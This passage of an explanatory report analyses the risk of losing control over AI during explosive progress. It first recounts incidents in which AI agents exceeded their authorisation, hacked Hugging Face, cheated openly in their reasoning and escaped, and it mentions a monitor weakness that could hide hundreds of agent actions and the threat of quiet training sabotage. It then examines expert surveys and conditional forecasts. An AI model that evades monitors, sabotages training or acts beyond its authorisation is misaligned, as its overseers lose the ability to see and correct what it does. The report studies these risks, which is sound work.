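Nobody knows how many incidents have gone unnoticed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this. An agent that used such a weakness to influence the training of a later model might go unnoticed and so cause no pause. The absence of any reported gain in capability is therefore reassuring about the clumsy, conspicuous behaviour of July, but it is much weaker evidence about careful sabotage.

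The public record also covers only part of what companies have found. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November over at least 80 incidents, most of them previously unpublished, according to Inc. Russia. He alleges that OpenAI knew of the dangers and did not isolate its experimental systems well enough. OpenAI denies that it has systematically neglected safety and says that all major developers face similar risks. The two counts may use different definitions, but both far exceed the few cases that outsiders can examine in detail.

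Even the best-documented case has gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out most of the missed warnings. METR has since said that a proper investigation would need, among other things, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI has now offered four outside groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. But it will still agree in advance which models and training periods one of them, Apollo Research, may study, and it can withhold material.

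One of the July investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". That is a personal view, and the September escape has already provided a smaller warning. But the worry is reasonable. The July agents wrote openly about cheating in their chains of thought. A model better at evading monitors could break the same rules and give its developer less reason to stop.

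The developer must also be willing to stop. OpenAI says it expects to "hit pause" again, and so far it has done so when an incident was serious and public. But both of its training pauses came well before anything like explosive progress. If progress were ten times as fast, a company that paused for 11 days would lose more than three and a half months of progress at today's rate, and a rival that kept going would gain all of it.

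## What forecasts say about speed and loss of control together

Nobody has seen explosive AI progress yet, so any estimate of how likely people would be to lose control during it relies on judgement. Several groups have asked AI researchers and skilled forecasters about the speed of AI progress and about catastrophe, but almost always in separate questions.

### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts runs the largest of these surveys, and its *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. Each participant answered one of three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions covered the likelihood that future AI advances would cause it, that they would cause it within the next 100 years, and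 that it would result from people's inability to control advanced AI.

None of the three versions of the question mentions how fast AI improves. The third comes closest to loss of control, but an answer to it gives only a minimum for the probability of that loss, since people could lose control without such a severe result.

The median answer to the first version was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with a Harvard event audience's answers to a similar question, which had a median of about 50%. The two questions were worded slightly differently and asked two years apart, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend the event.

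AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at such venues than they used to.

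The median for extinction or disempowerment doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. The doubling makes the change look larger than it was. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so the median would have fallen below 10% if another few percent of respondents had chosen a lower number.

On speed, the survey's respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 in the 2023 round to 2042. But when AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. An arrival date also doesn't show how fast progress will be, since AI could reach that level in 2042 by steady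 improvement or in 2060 after a sudden jump.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May from its standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave a median chance of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

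The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Such a catastrophe need not involve loss of control, since a terrorist could cause it with an AI that obeyed every instruction.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 researchers and experts on the risk of extinction before 2050 or a comparable "permanent and serious loss of human control over the future", a definition that did not mention speed. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, while others thought it low or impossible to estimate.

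### The nearest thing to a conditional forecast

None of these studies directly measured the link between explosive progress and loss of control. To do that, a survey would have to ask respondents how likely humans are to lose control if progress is explosive, and how likely if it isn't.

One small study used the right structure but asked about different events. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. Progress would count as tripled if "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better algorithms, grew by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

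The participants also estimated the chance of four extreme events, first with no assumption about the speed of progress and then assuming it had become three or ten times as fast. The events included global energy use doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. In the first set of estimates, the experts' median was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave much higher probabilities when they assumed faster progress, with similar relative increases.

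Suppose both groups doubled their estimates when assuming faster progress, from 20% to 40% and from 0.4% to 0.8%. They would agree that faster progress makes such events twice as likely, but still disagree widely about how likely the events are. Similarly, two people could agree that an explosion would greatly increase the chance of losing control, even if one of them thought that people would almost certainly keep it.

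The pilot's evidence for a link between speed and upheaval comes from the forecasts of 18 people. Those forecasts don't show whether humans would lose control, because people who were firmly in charge might choose to double the world's energy use. A threefold acceleration is also milder than what most accounts of an explosion describe. METR calls the results only suggestive because participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

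For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen of the 25 worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

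This is good evidence that many people who work on AI find the argument from speed persuasive. It is weaker evidence about researchers in general, because the interviewers invited 182 people, and many of those who accepted had published on the subject or knew someone in the study. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as a process that, past a certain point, "no longer requires human intervention". An interviewee who accepted that definition had already agreed that the process would run without people, though people might still be able to stop it.

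In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. "Plausible" could mean a 5% chance to one person and a 60% chance to another, and the survey includes no comparison with AI that does not improve itself.

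Large groups of experts can answer conditional questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks under two scenarios. But the scenarios differed in how much effort governments and organisations put into reducing the risks, not in how fast AI improved.

### What separate answers can and cannot imply

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of explosive progress and a 10% chance of losing control. The chance of both could be as low as zero and can't exceed the 10% chance of losing control. Dividing by 20% gives the chance of losing control if progress is explosive, which could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

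| Chance of both | Chance of losing control in an explosion | Chance of losing control without one | Share of losses of control that come with an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 2% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 6% | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

All four rows are consistent with the same two answers. In the first row, an explosion rules out loss of control. In the second, explosions and loss of control are unrelated. In the last, people lose control only if there is an explosion.

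The chance of both an explosion and loss of control can be no higher than the smaller of their separate chances. If those chances add up to more than 100%, the chance of both must be at least the amount above 100%; otherwise it can be as low as zero. For example, someone who gives an explosion an 80% chance and loss of control a 50% chance must give at least a 30% chance to both happening. That implies at least a 37.5% chance (30% ÷ 80%) of losing control if there is an explosion.

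In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 16 of the 25 transcripts include doubts, on technical grounds, that growth would be explosive, and 17 include the worry about AI outpacing human control. At least eight must therefore include both, so a researcher can evidently fear that fast progress will lead to loss of control without being convinced that progress will be explosive.

The rule is unreliable when applied to published medians. The 20% and 10% in the example happen to match the pilot experts' median for a threefold acceleration and the AI Impacts median for extinction or disempowerment, but different people gave those answers, and only the acceleration forecast has a deadline. The result also depends heavily on whose forecast is used. With the superforecasters' 8% in place of the experts' 20%, the chance of losing control in an explosion could be anything from 0% to 100%.

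Comparing medians could mislead even if the same people had answered both questions. For example, three forecasters might give explosive progress a 5%, 20% and 40% chance, and loss of control a 10%, 10% and 40% chance, respectively. The medians, 20% and 10%, seem to imply that the chance of losing control in an explosion is at most 50%. Yet the first and third forecasters could both be certain that an explosion would lead to loss of control. Real experts also disagreed widely about speed in early results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, according to a summary of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

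A survey could avoid all this by asking each person for the chance of an explosion as well as the two conditional chances. The other probabilities follow from those three.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project says in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that its forecasts now assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government intervention to slow it down. This assumption affects the link between fast progress and loss of control. The project's earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had been assuming there would be none.

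One milestone in the forecasts is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project estimates that AI has been advancing about 70–90% as fast as its *AI 2027* scenario predicted. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

Assuming that nobody holds AI back is a sensible way to forecast what the technology allows, but readers can easily mistake the result for a forecast of what will happen. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by some date under that assumption. If there is a 40% chance that people do hold AI back, and doing so always delays the milestone past that date, the overall chance is 30%.

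The condition that nobody slows AI down also removes a selection effect, which is that people who keep control may choose slower progress. Under this condition, controlled futures are as fast as the technology permits, just like most uncontrolled ones. We therefore can't use the project's timelines to judge whether explosive progress would be more common after people had lost control, or how likely people are to lose control in the real world, where a government or company might slow down to make its AI safer.

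We don't know how often people would do that. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years, and another 34% said the same of faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys had different samples and questions, so they don't reliably show a trend, and few of these researchers could impose a slowdown anyway.

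Poor control could slow AI progress even if nobody wanted to hold back. A forecaster at the project suggests that "epistemics and alignment" could become the bottleneck for the automated coder. If engineers can't trust an AI to report honestly or do what they intended, they have to check its work, which makes it less useful.

### Whether people who expect speed also expect to lose control

In the METR pilot, the experts thought both rapid acceleration and extreme events more likely than the superforecasters did, but the groups' disagreement about speed explains little of their disagreement about danger. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, their median estimates of the chance of a threefold acceleration nearly converged, at 20.5% and 18%. When they assumed that this acceleration would happen, the gap between their estimates of extreme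 events remained.

The superforecasters' written reasons help explain this. They doubted that AI would cause such events even after a large acceleration, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene. So they disagreed with the experts partly about whether people could respond in time, which is close to the question of control.

In the institute's larger panel, the superforecasters' median date for AGI is three years earlier than the experts', yet more of the superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (69.8%, compared with 57.5% of the experts). Neither question covers explosive progress or loss of control, but the answers count against any simple rule that people who expect AGI sooner also fear AI more.

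Even when people who expect explosive AI progress also expect loss of human control, the reason may have little to do with the events themselves. The same books and essays often argue for both, so someone who reads them may adopt both beliefs together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Field and colleagues found that researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research and discussed it regularly at work, while academics were more sceptical. Some interviewees said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies.

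A correlation between forecasters' beliefs about two events also doesn't show that the events themselves are correlated. Suppose one forecaster gives explosive progress a 60% chance and loss of control a 50% chance, while another gives them 10% and 5%. The first forecaster expects more of both, but each might think that explosive progress wouldn't change the chance of losing control, which would stay at 50% for the first and 5% for the second.

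Forecasters' answers can also be uncorrelated even when every forecaster thinks an explosion and loss of control are linked. If they all gave an explosion a 20% chance and loss of control a 10% chance, their answers would show no correlation because they didn't differ. Every forecaster could still be convinced that people would lose control only in an explosion.

Averaging forecasts can even create a link between an explosion and loss of control that no forecaster believes in. The first two forecasters' averages are 35% for an explosion, 27.5% for losing control, and about 15% for both, which implies a 44% chance of losing control if there is an explosion. The rise from 27.5% to 44% makes sense for someone who doesn't know which forecaster to trust, because an explosion would be a reason to trust the first one more, and that forecaster is also more worried about control. But both forecasters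 think an explosion has no effect on control, so neither would expect preventing one to make people safer.
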